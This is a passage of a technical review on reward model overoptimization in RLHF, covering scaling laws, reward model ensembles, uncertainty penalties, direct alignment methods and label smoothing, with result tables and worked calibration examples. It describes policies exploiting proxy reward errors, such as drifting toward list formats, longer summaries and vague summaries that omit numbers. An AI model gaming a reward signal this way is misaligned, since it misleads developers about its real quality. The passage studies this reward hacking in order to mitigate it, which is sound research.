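| N | KL distance | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
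| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is flat around its peak. Between N = 64 and N = 1,000, gold reward stays within 5% of the maximum, so a test on few prompts could easily miss the start of the decline.

Larger reward models had a lower β. If β in the example falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the peak rises from 0.8 to 1.07 and moves from N = 147 to about N = 3,300. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every size of reward model, so β accounted for nearly all the improvement. That curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so the peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 0.42, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from a KL distance of 37 to 148 and raises it from 0.91 to 1.46.

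PPO needed far more KL distance than best-of-N for both the rise and the decline, so KL distance can't be used to compare the two methods. The curves look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although PPO reached a higher peak.

More training data also raised gold reward and reduced the decline, but α and β varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting more data helped more than repeating the same data. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, close to the 0.693 of random guessing. Four passes lowered it only to 0.684 and did not change gold reward, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

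Gao and colleagues attribute α to random noise, which makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward. They attribute the downturn in gold reward, and therefore β, mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep favoring length after extra length stops helping. Temperature scaling can correct the predicted rise, but it cannot prevent the downturn.

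They did not report a calibration error for each reward model. The closest they came was testing whether reward models with equal validation loss were equally robust, regardless of their size and training data. They found only weak evidence of this. Log loss penalizes both poor ranking and misplaced confidence, so a strong relationship between validation loss and robustness would have indirectly supported measuring calibration.

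The formulas also predict the effect of retraining the reward model during optimization. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, splitting the optimization into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. With α = 0.42, β = 0.15 and d = 6, four rounds would add about 1.25 to the 0.91 from a single round. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good on the new policy's responses as the original was on the old policy's, and the researchers did not test it.

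### How much optimization a dataset supports

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) revises these scaling laws to add the missing formula for data. It concludes that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL distance the developer allows.

Their argument treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of these are relevant to any given prompt. Since the data contain no information about other responses, a policy can do no better than return the best of roughly 2pM candidates. The maximum of m normal draws grows no faster than σ√(2 log m). Separately, a policy within KL distance K of the starting policy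 can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these limits give

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and reward models that come within a constant factor of this limit. In this account, gold reward rises with the square root of KL distance, as in the original experiment, but only until the policy has used up the information in the comparisons.

The reward model in their proof gives each response its posterior mean, so its scores are perfectly calibrated and the policy's expected gold reward always equals its expected proxy reward. Gold reward then levels off as K increases but never falls. But the ceiling still applies, and only more data can raise it.

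For developers, the formula implies that K should grow with log M. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more units of KL distance, so in best-of-N, N can grow in proportion to M. The formula doesn't give the right N for a particular dataset, because p is unknown.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached. For the smallest proxies, growth in proportion to √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

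A formula with log M in place of √log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The exact formula is therefore less certain than the conclusion that returns diminish steeply. √log M increases by only 40% as M rises from 600 to 300,000.

One comparison by Aouad and colleagues bears on calibration, although they did not measure it. In the noisy condition, they drew each label at random with the probability implied by the gold model's margin, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. Like label smoothing, this discourages extreme margins, so these proxies were probably better calibrated to the gold model's confidence than proxies trained on labels that always matched the gold model's preference. Peak gold reward grew similarly with M in both conditions. However, the noisy labels also contain less information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of calibration.

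The experiment did not include reinforcement learning. Its second optimization method assigned new probabilities to the same 8,192 responses, weighting each by an exponential of its score. Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn mainly to the policy developing a new kind of response, which neither method allows.

### Combining several reward models

A larger reward model requires a larger pretrained language model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried a cheaper option, which was to train five copies of a small reward model and combine their scores. The copies saw the same data but had different random seeds, which changed the order of the examples and the initial weights of the layer that outputs the score. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores:

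- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores, which they call worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimization

The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of the proxies had 44 million. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran the experiments with 25% of the training labels flipped. They found a decline hard to observe without this noise. (Label noise also brought out the decline in the best-of-N curves of Wen and colleagues.)

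With best-of-12,500 sampling, ensembles achieved up to about 30% higher final gold reward than a single reward model when labels had no noise. With noise, the gain was up to 70% according to the paper's abstract and about 75% according to its results. These percentages compare the ends of the curves, where single models had often passed their peak, so they overstate the advantage over a single model when optimization is stopped at the right time. In best-of-N, gold reward did not decline under the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy.

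In PPO without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without visibly reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which made the policy noticeably worse. Ensembles still outperformed single reward models when the researchers raised the share of flipped labels to 35%.

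Averaging and conservative scoring both helped, but how much each contributed depended on the optimization method. In best-of-N with noisy labels, averaging alone produced nearly all of the benefit. Responses chosen by the mean beat those chosen by a single reward model on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the worst-case rule and 58.2% for the uncertainty-weighted rule. In PPO with the smallest proxies (7 million parameters), the mean won only 50.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% and 59.0% for the two conservative rules.

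The variance of the scores suggests a reason for the difference. With noisy labels, the variance within the ensemble grew about 2.5-fold during PPO against the mean, but only by about 20% with a penalty on variance. Reinforcement learning evidently moves the policy toward responses that a few members overrate, unless something discourages it.

Coste and colleagues did not measure calibration either, but they compared validation log loss with robustness. Among single reward models trained on noise-free labels, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so a relationship may still exist across a wider range, but the result suggests that log loss cannot be used to pick out the most robust of several similar reward models.

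Averaging can even improve the gold curve while making calibration worse. In the Gaussian model described earlier, halving a reward model's raw scores calibrates them. If five such reward models share half of their error variance, averaging them reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6 and raises the gold reward of best-of-64 from 1.66 to 1.85. But halving is too strong a correction for the less noisy average, so the ensemble is underconfident: the expected gold reward is 25% further from the mean than the averaged score is.

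Adding more ensemble members in this example would soon stop helping. Even with an unlimited number, the shared half of the error would remain and gold reward would reach only 1.91, compared with 2.34 when selecting by the gold reward itself.

### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how much of the error is shared in practice. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preference data. This gave them 25 reward models per task and size, so they could compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

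The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences were clearer under optimization. Two models with different pretraining ranked the same summary highest out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two that shared their pretraining. Best-of-64 selection raised the average reward by 2.21 when scored by the model used for selection, but by only 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining.

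The table shows how this affected the curve when an assistant was trained with reinforcement learning to be helpful, using the smallest proxies (220 million parameters). A larger reward model supplied the gold reward.

| KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | Five pretraining seeds, mean | Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
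| 0.100 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.050 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

The ensemble was much more robust when its members had different pretraining, but gold reward still fell once the penalty was low enough. Subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean reward, which should discourage responses the members disagree on, gave a worse result than using the mean alone. Most of the overoptimization disappeared with larger proxy reward models. At 3 billion parameters, reducing the penalty from 0.025 to 0.010 lowered the single model's gold reward only from 2.32 to 2.25 and raised that of the ensemble with different pretraining from 2.55 to 2.65.

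These figures probably understate the decline, because the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model to compare responses, they found more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs.

Policies also exploited errors shared by every member of an ensemble. The share of helpful-assistant responses written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When a different reward model scored summaries for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short, vague ones that left out numbers. All the members gave these responses high scores, so disagreement between them could not be used to detect the errors. The researchers note that ensemble members tend to disagree about borderline cases, but may all extrapolate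 in the same wrong direction on examples far from the training data, so the ensemble can underestimate uncertainty there.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalizes this result. As an ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one that is best for the members' average reward. That policy is also best for the gold reward if the members' errors cancel on average, but it inherits any bias the members share.

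The worst-case rule also depends on the constant offset of each member's scores, which pairwise calibration does not measure. Suppose one member scores responses A and B at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1.5. The lowest scores are 0 and 1, so the worst-case rule chooses B. If the second member adds 10 to both of its scores, the lowest scores become 2 and 1, and the rule chooses A. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero. They did not measure the resulting models' calibration.

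### Several outputs from one network

Storing and running five reward models takes a lot of memory and compute. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, instead gave one network three output layers and used the lowest of the three scores. The policy and the proxy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. With a single reward model, gold reward rose and then fell during PPO. The three-output version avoided much of that decline and reached a similar gold reward to three separate reward models.

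Unlike the other ensemble studies, this one examined calibration. It plotted accuracy against confidence for different ways of combining the outputs and found that taking the lowest score, the rule it used against overoptimization, was "technically miscalibrated". At high confidence, this rule made the reward model underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence implied.

The plots don't establish that underconfidence helped, because taking the minimum also changes the ranking of responses, and that change could account for the entire improvement. Ahmed and colleagues also cite Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble with a shared network was better calibrated on summarization tasks but that its uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

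### Uncertainty about a particular response

Average calibration and uncertainty about a particular response affect selection differently. Suppose two responses to a prompt have raw scores of 2 and 3, and gold rewards vary around zero with a variance of 1. The noise variance is 1 for the first response and 3 for the second, perhaps because the reward model has seen few examples similar to the second. Their expected gold rewards are 2/(1 + 1) = 1 and 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75, so the response with the lower score is the better choice.

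Temperature scaling preserves the order of the two responses, but a penalty that varies by response can change it. Subtracting 0.6 times the noise variance gives scores of 1.4 and 1.2 and ranks the better response first.

A low ECE does not show that a reward model can make such distinctions. For example, a reward model might be 80% confident on 1,000 pairs but rank 95% of the 500 familiar pairs correctly and only 65% of the 500 unfamiliar ones. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so these pairs add nothing to its ECE. If optimization then produces mostly unfamiliar responses, the model's confidence will be 15 percentage points too high on most of them.

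A useful penalty can also make calibration worse. If a reward model's scores are right on average, subtracting a positive amount from each one makes them too low. Penalties help when the scores leave out information about their reliability. If each score already equaled the expected gold reward given everything known about the response, including how reliable the score is, a penalty could not improve choices on average.

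### Penalties from a single reward model

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate that reliability without an ensemble. A reward model's last layer turns a vector e, which represents the prompt and response, into a score. The researchers define the uncertainty of the score as

U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

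where b is a constant and the matrix M summarizes the vectors of all the responses in the training data. U is small for a response that resembles many training examples and large for one that does not. If M has a value of 1,000 along a common direction and 10 along a rare one, a vector in the rare direction is √100, or 10, times as uncertain as one of the same length in the common direction. The justification for the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, so its value for real reward models is an empirical matter.

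The researchers tested U on dialogue and summarization, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model and 7-billion-parameter proxies. As PPO widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, U rose too. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not track the gap reliably on summarization, and increasing the ensemble to five did not fix this.

One way to use U is to subtract a multiple of it from each response's score. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too cautious, because it assumes the worst about every response at once. Their alternative, AdvPO, optimizes the policy against the reward function that is least favorable to its responses as a whole, among those plausible given the training data. It also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of acceptable reference responses. Gold reward rose and then fell in both tasks with ordinary PPO, while the AdvPO policy kept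 a high gold reward and stayed at a small KL distance.

They also trained policies with reward models based on human preferences and compared the responses using a combination of GPT-4 and human judges.

| Comparison | Dialogue: win / tie / lose | Summarization: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs. PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
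| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |

Much of AdvPO's advantage in summarization came from the reference responses. Its lead over PPO shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO also used them. The remaining lead is evidence that accounting for uncertainty helps. The experiments compare U with the gap between proxy and gold reward, but do not test whether the implied range contains the gold reward as often as it should. A penalty can reorder responses using only their relative uncertainty, so U could be useful even if badly calibrated.

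*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each and used their disagreement in a modified form of PPO. Its main result was that the gold rewards of the policies' responses varied less than with ordinary PPO. Lower variance makes a bad outcome less likely, but it is a different benefit from a higher or later peak in gold reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) modifies best-of-N to choose the response with the highest score minus λ times its uncertainty. It compares this rule with selection by score alone and by uncertainty alone on math and reasoning problems.

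*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) comes closest to combining calibration with a penalty that varies by response. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, uses the median as the score, and treats the width of an interval around the median as the uncertainty. Conformal prediction adjusts the intervals on held-out data so that they contain the true value at a stated rate, such as 90%. Policy training then takes the interval width into account.

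The usual guarantee for conformal prediction holds only on average, over responses like those in the held-out data. The intervals can be too narrow for some types of response if they are too wide for others, and the guarantee no longer applies once the policy starts to produce different responses.

It is also unclear which method estimates uncertainty best. *RewardUQ* compared several methods without training any policies, so that differences in policy training would not affect the comparison. The best method varied from case to case. Starting from a language model already fine-tuned for related tasks improved accuracy.

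### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods such as DPO skip the reward model and train the policy on comparisons. The trained policy still defines an implicit reward for each response, equal to a constant times the logarithm of the response's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods overoptimize too. They trained summarization policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure.

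The policy's summarization win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as KL distance increased. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these curves well, although a quadratic in d was about as accurate. When the KL constraint was loose, policies often performed best a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking held-out comparisons did not predict policy quality.

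Rafailov and colleagues did not measure calibration, but the three methods' loss functions should affect it differently. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which encourages calibration. IPO penalizes the squared difference between each margin and 1. If judges prefer a response 70% of the time, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.4, which the sigmoid would convert to a confidence of only 60%. IPO was nonetheless the least prone to overoptimization, and at the largest model size it showed little or none. This may be because it also kept policies closer to their starting point.

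### Effects on the curve and on calibration

The table lists the main choices, with effects on calibration that follow from theory marked as expected.

| Modeling choice | Effect on gold reward | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Higher, later peak | Not reported |
| More comparisons | Higher peak, with steeply diminishing returns | Not measured |
| Random labels drawn from the gold model's confidence | Peak grows with data in a similar way | Not measured; less overconfidence expected |
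| Dividing all scores by a constant | None in best-of-N | Can correct overall over- or underconfidence |
| Mean of several reward models | Higher; a decline often remains | Not measured; underconfidence expected if members are calibrated |
| Different pretraining for each member | Later, smaller decline than with different fine-tuning alone | Not measured |
| Lowest score in an ensemble | No decline in best-of-N; smaller decline in PPO | Underconfident at high confidence in the one study that checked |
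| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | Ranges from no decline to a worse result than the plain mean | Not measured; scores too low on average expected |
| Penalty based on distance from the training data | Smaller decline in PPO | Not measured; scores too low on average expected |
| IPO in place of DPO | Smaller decline, at a lower KL distance | Not measured; underconfidence expected |

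## Label smoothing in reward model training

Label smoothing moves a reward model's training targets of 1 and 0 closer together. It changes the model's confidence directly, without changing the data or the architecture, so it could help test whether calibration protects against overoptimization. The results are hard to interpret, though, because smoothing can make calibration better or worse and can also change which responses score highest. Most experiments with smoothing have measured accuracy or policy quality instead of calibration, so a better policy after smoothing doesn't show that calibration was the cause.

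### The smoothed pairwise loss

Let Δ be the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. If the rejected response gets a weight of ε, the loss is

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

and its slope with respect to the margin is

σ(Δ) − (1 − ε).

With label smoothing, training widens the margin while the reward model's confidence is below 1 − ε and narrows it when confidence is higher. If judges always choose the same response, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 0.1, that margin is 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence.

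Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, rewrite the loss in a form that makes its effect easier to see:

L = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ.

The smoothed loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss plus ε times the margin, so smoothing adds ε to the slope of the loss for every pair. If the margin is 3, ordinary training widens it with a strength of 0.05, whereas smoothing with ε = 0.1 narrows it with the same strength. If the margin is −3, perhaps because the label is wrong, smoothing reduces the push toward the label only from 0.95 to 0.85. Smoothing therefore limits confidence on pairs that the reward model already ranks as labelled, but it gives little protection against a wrong label.

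When judges disagree, smoothing pulls the target toward 50%. If they prefer a response with probability p, the smoothed loss is lowest at a confidence of

(1 − 2ε)p + ε.

| True preference | Target at ε = 0.1 | True margin | Margin at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 88.1% | 80.5% | 2 | 1.42 |
| 98.2% | 88.6% | 4 | 2.05 |
| 100% | 90% | Unlimited | 2.20 |

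### Conflicting targets

Suppose three responses to a prompt have true scores of 0, 2 and 4. The margin is 2 for each neighboring pair and 4 for the outer pair. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed targets correspond to margins of 1.42 for each neighboring pair and 2.05 for the outer pair. No three scores can produce these margins, because the outer margin must equal the sum of the two neighboring margins, which is about 2.8.

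No set of scores can match all three smoothed targets. If the three pairs are equally common, the loss is lowest at margins of about 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4. The reward model then gives the preferred response a probability of 77% in the neighboring pairs, below even the smoothed target of 80.5%, and 92% in the outer pair, above its target of 88.6%. The ranking doesn't change, and the margins are those from training without smoothing divided by about 1.65, so in this symmetrical case smoothing is equivalent to temperature scaling.

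With other sets of comparisons, smoothing can reverse a ranking. Take four responses with true scores of 0, 2, 3 and 4. Judges compare the second with the first, the third with the second, and the fourth only with the first. Ordinary training on enough judgments recovers the true scores. Smoothed training gives the responses 0, 1.42, 2.19 and 2.05, so the third outranks the fourth. This happens because smoothing shrinks the fourth response's single margin of 4 more than the margins of 2 and 1 that add up to the third response's score.

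Preference datasets often contain only one pair per prompt. Smoothing alone does not change which response is preferred in an isolated pair, but a reward model learns from features that responses to different prompts share, so training on one pair affects the scores in others. Smoothing can therefore change the order of the scores, which is the only way it can affect best-of-N.

### When smoothing improves calibration

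Label smoothing helps when a reward model has become overconfident by memorizing its training labels. Without smoothing, such a model approaches 100% confidence on every pair. If it ranks 75% of new pairs correctly, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 percentage points. With ε = 0.1, its confidence approaches 90% and the gap falls to 15 points. An ε of 0.25 would close the gap on average, but the model would still be equally confident about easy and hard pairs.

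Label smoothing makes an otherwise calibrated reward model underconfident by 2ε(p − 0.5), where p is the preference probability. At ε = 0.1, this is 4 percentage points for pairs with a 70% preference and 8 for pairs with a 90% preference. Anthropic's early preference models were calibrated or slightly underconfident after a single pass through the data, so smoothing would probably have made their calibration worse.

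Noisy labels lower a reward model's confidence even without smoothing. Flipping each label with probability ε gives, on average, the same loss as smoothing that moves weight ε to the opposite label. Suppose all judges would agree on a pair after careful thought, but 10% of the recorded labels are wrong. Training without smoothing leads to 90% confidence, which matches the recorded labels but is below the 100% agreement the judges would reach. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers confidence to 82%, which is too low for both the recorded labels and the judges' considered preferences.

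In the earlier experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of their training labels. By this equivalence, that shrinks margins on average as much as smoothing with ε = 0.25, yet overoptimization became easier to observe. Flipping also adds random errors that smoothing does not, so the two aren't interchangeable on a finite dataset. But the result shows that shrinking the margins was not enough to prevent overoptimization.

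### Modeling the errors in the likelihood

A developer who thinks that some labels are wrong can include the errors in the reward model's predictions instead of softening the targets. Christiano and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the better option is obvious. Half of the random answers agree with the person's real preference, so the predicted chance of the recorded label is

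P(label) = 0.9 σ(Δ) + 0.05.

More generally, with an error rate of η, the prediction is (1 − 2η)σ(Δ) + η. This has the same form as the smoothed target, but it changes the prediction and leaves the label at 1 or 0. If the assumed error rate is right, the learned margins match the true preferences. In the example with true scores of 0, 2 and 4 and 10% of labels flipped, training recovers margins of 2, 2 and 4. Smoothing would instead have shrunk the margins more than the flipped labels already do.

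The two methods also respond differently to labels that look wrong. The table shows how strongly one example pushes the margin toward its label when ε and η are both 5%. A negative number means training narrows the margin.

| Current margin in favor of the labelled response | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Loss with an error term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
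| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

When a reward model is trained with an error term, a label that strongly contradicts its prediction has almost no effect on it. This helps if the label is wrong, but makes the model's confident mistakes hard to correct. With label smoothing, such a label has almost as much effect as in ordinary training.

The error term doesn't limit confidence, so if all the labels for a pair agree, the margin can grow indefinitely, as it can with the ordinary loss. The error term therefore suits a reward model that noisy labels have made underconfident, while smoothing suits one that has overfitted. Without the error term, σ(Δ) predicts the recorded label, whereas with it, σ(Δ) predicts what the judge would have chosen without the mistake. On a test set with noisy labels, a model trained with the error term will therefore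 look overconfident unless the calibration test applies the same error rate to its predictions.

### Simulated robots with a known reward

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested label smoothing in a setting where the gold reward was known exactly. In this benchmark, simulated robots learn to walk or handle objects from comparisons between short clips of behavior. Simulated teachers compare the clips using the known reward, and some make human-like mistakes. One teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

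The researchers trained a walking robot on 500 comparisons from this teacher, with and without soft targets of 0.95 and 0.05. Smoothing improved the true reward only marginally over five runs, and they concluded that it was "not effective in handling corrupted labels". They describe the soft targets as following Christiano and colleagues, but softening targets is a different method from adding an error term, so B-Pref did not test the error term.

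The weak result is expected given the loss. The teacher's mistakes alone limit the reward model's confidence on obvious pairs to about 90%. Smoothing lowers this to 86% and reduces the influence of a wrong label by only about 5%. The policy also had relatively little chance to exploit a flawed reward model, because the reward model kept training on new comparisons of the policy's current behavior, which arrived in batches of 50. The experiment covered one task and did not measure calibration or ranking accuracy.

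Another result from Lee and colleagues is more favorable to soft labels. One of their teachers labeled both clips 0.5 when they were about equally good. On a harder task with a four-legged robot, this worked better than always picking the better clip, however small the difference. These labels were soft only when the clips were close in quality, so they gave the reward model information that uniform smoothing cannot.

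### Softening only the doubtful labels

Human preference datasets rarely record how close a comparison was. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimated this by training ten reward models with 7 billion parameters each on Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with the examples in a different order each time. The paper averaged the ten margins for each pair and called the result its preference strength. A negative value means that the reward models, on average, gave a higher score to the response that the human judge had rejected.

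About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative preference strength, even though the reward models had trained on those labels. In one pair, the user asked how to study efficiently for a test. The judge chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the preference strength was −5.86.

To check the estimates, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The lowest strengths are therefore a good sign of a wrong label, although by GPT-4's judgment, flipping the labels of the lowest 500 pairs would have made about one in six of them wrong. Like other ensembles, the ten reward models could also share errors and miss the same wrong labels.

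The researchers then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and models trained on either of the next two were right about half the time. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth made those pairs about as useful as normal ones.

Smoothing had different effects in different parts of the data:

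- In the bottom tenth, soft labels prevented the overfitting to wrong labels that occurred in ordinary training.
- Among pairs that the reward models found nearly equal, soft labels had almost no effect.
- In the top tenth, ordinary training quickly reduced the training loss to near zero while the validation loss rose. Soft labels slowed the fall in training loss and improved accuracy considerably.

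Smoothing helped in the top tenth by reducing overfitting. The labels there were mostly correct, and smoothing kept the reward model from becoming ever more confident about them. The result in the bottom tenth is probably due to label correction. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same data, gives smoothing values of 0.05 and 0.2 for the bottom tenth and 0.8 for the top tenth. Under the formula in the paper, these values would leave most of the wrong labels' weight in place and reverse the correct labels. The values make sense only as the weight on the response that the judge chose. If that is what they are, the soft labels in the bottom tenth almost completely reversed the original ones.

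### Flipping, margins and soft labels in policy training

The researchers also tried an adaptive margin, which requires a larger difference in score for pairs with a higher preference strength. The loss becomes −log σ(Δ − μ), where μ is the preference strength. (Both papers print μ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training.)

In theory, an adaptive margin makes calibration worse. Suppose judges prefer a response 88% of the time and the ensemble has correctly estimated a margin of 2. The ordinary loss would be lowest at Δ = 2, but the adaptive-margin loss is lowest at Δ − 2 = 2, so Δ doubles to 4, which implies 98% confidence. If this kind of reward model leads to a better policy, it does so despite being less well calibrated.

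The companion paper's own method uses σ(μ) as the soft label. For the pair about studying, the label changes from 1 to 0.003, which reverses the human choice. A pair with no clear winner gets a label near 0.5, and one with a preference strength of 9.16 gets 0.9999. The method therefore trains the new reward model to reproduce the ensemble's average margins, and labels for strong preferences remain almost as hard as before.

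In full training runs, the ordinary reward model's validation accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps, near the end of the first pass through the data, and then fell. Reward models trained with flipped or softened labels stayed stable. The ordinary model reached a higher peak on the original validation labels, but not on labels that GPT-4 had cleaned, so part of its advantage came from learning the judges' mistakes.

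*Secrets of RLHF* trained its policies using PPO with no KL penalty. KL distance from the starting policy rose rapidly and erratically late in training with the ordinary reward model or the adaptive margin alone, but steadily with the three reward models that corrected or softened suspect labels. Those three also gave more stable response perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. These are signs of a healthier training run, but a policy can still get worse while its KL distance rises steadily.

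The companion paper directly compares the finished policies to one trained with an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the comparisons on 100 prompts of each kind.

| Reward model | Harmful prompts: win / tie / lose | Ordinary requests: win / tie / lose | Summaries: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 66 / 24 / 10 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 53 / 5 / 42 |
| Adaptive margin | 22 / 72 / 6 | 21 / 58 / 21 | 65 / 10 / 25 |
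| Flipped labels and adaptive margin | 59 / 35 / 6 | 28 / 56 / 16 | 67 / 8 / 25 |
| Soft labels from preference strength | 69 / 24 / 7 | 24 / 60 / 16 | 64 / 8 / 28 |

Soft labels produced a much better policy on harmful prompts, but flipping the suspect labels worked about as well. On summaries, the adaptive margin alone matched soft labels. The differences on ordinary requests are small enough to be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, a broader set of difficult questions, the policy trained with soft labels beat the ordinary one 55.3% of the time. Its answers were also longer, averaging 386 tokens compared with 338, which may have influenced the judge.

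None of these comparisons includes a calibration error, but plots of the reward models' predicted probabilities give some indication of calibration. In both the ordinary model and one trained with 10% of labels flipped, most probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1, on validation pairs as well as training pairs. This took half as many steps with the flipped labels. Since the reward models ranked only about 70% of the original validation pairs correctly, such extreme probabilities imply severe overconfidence. Label correction evidently improved the policy without removing this overconfidence, so better calibration probably doesn't explain the gain.

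The comparisons also provide little evidence about resistance to heavier optimization. Each policy was evaluated only once, at the end of training, so its quality could have peaked earlier or could have fallen with further training.

### Updating labels as the reward model learns

Training an ensemble of ten reward models to find doubtful labels takes a lot of compute. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) uses a single reward model and softens labels as it trains. After each pass through the data, the method computes the reward model's preference probability for each pair and moves the label partway toward that probability. The next pass trains on the updated labels.

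How soft a label becomes depends on how much evidence supports it. Suppose the reward model starts at 50% for every pair and each update moves the label a tenth of the way toward the current prediction. If a comparison appears only once and barely affects the reward model, its label falls from 1 to 0.67 after ten updates and continues toward 0.5. If the same two responses are compared 1,000 times and judges prefer one 70% of the time, the reward model learns this quickly and the labels settle near 0.7.

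The researchers show that, in a simplified setting where every response has its own score, the method learns the true preference probabilities for pairs with enough comparisons and largely ignores pairs that were rarely compared. With ordinary training, the margin for a pair that judges compared only once would grow without limit. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning could then select the winning response because of a single, possibly mistaken, judgment.

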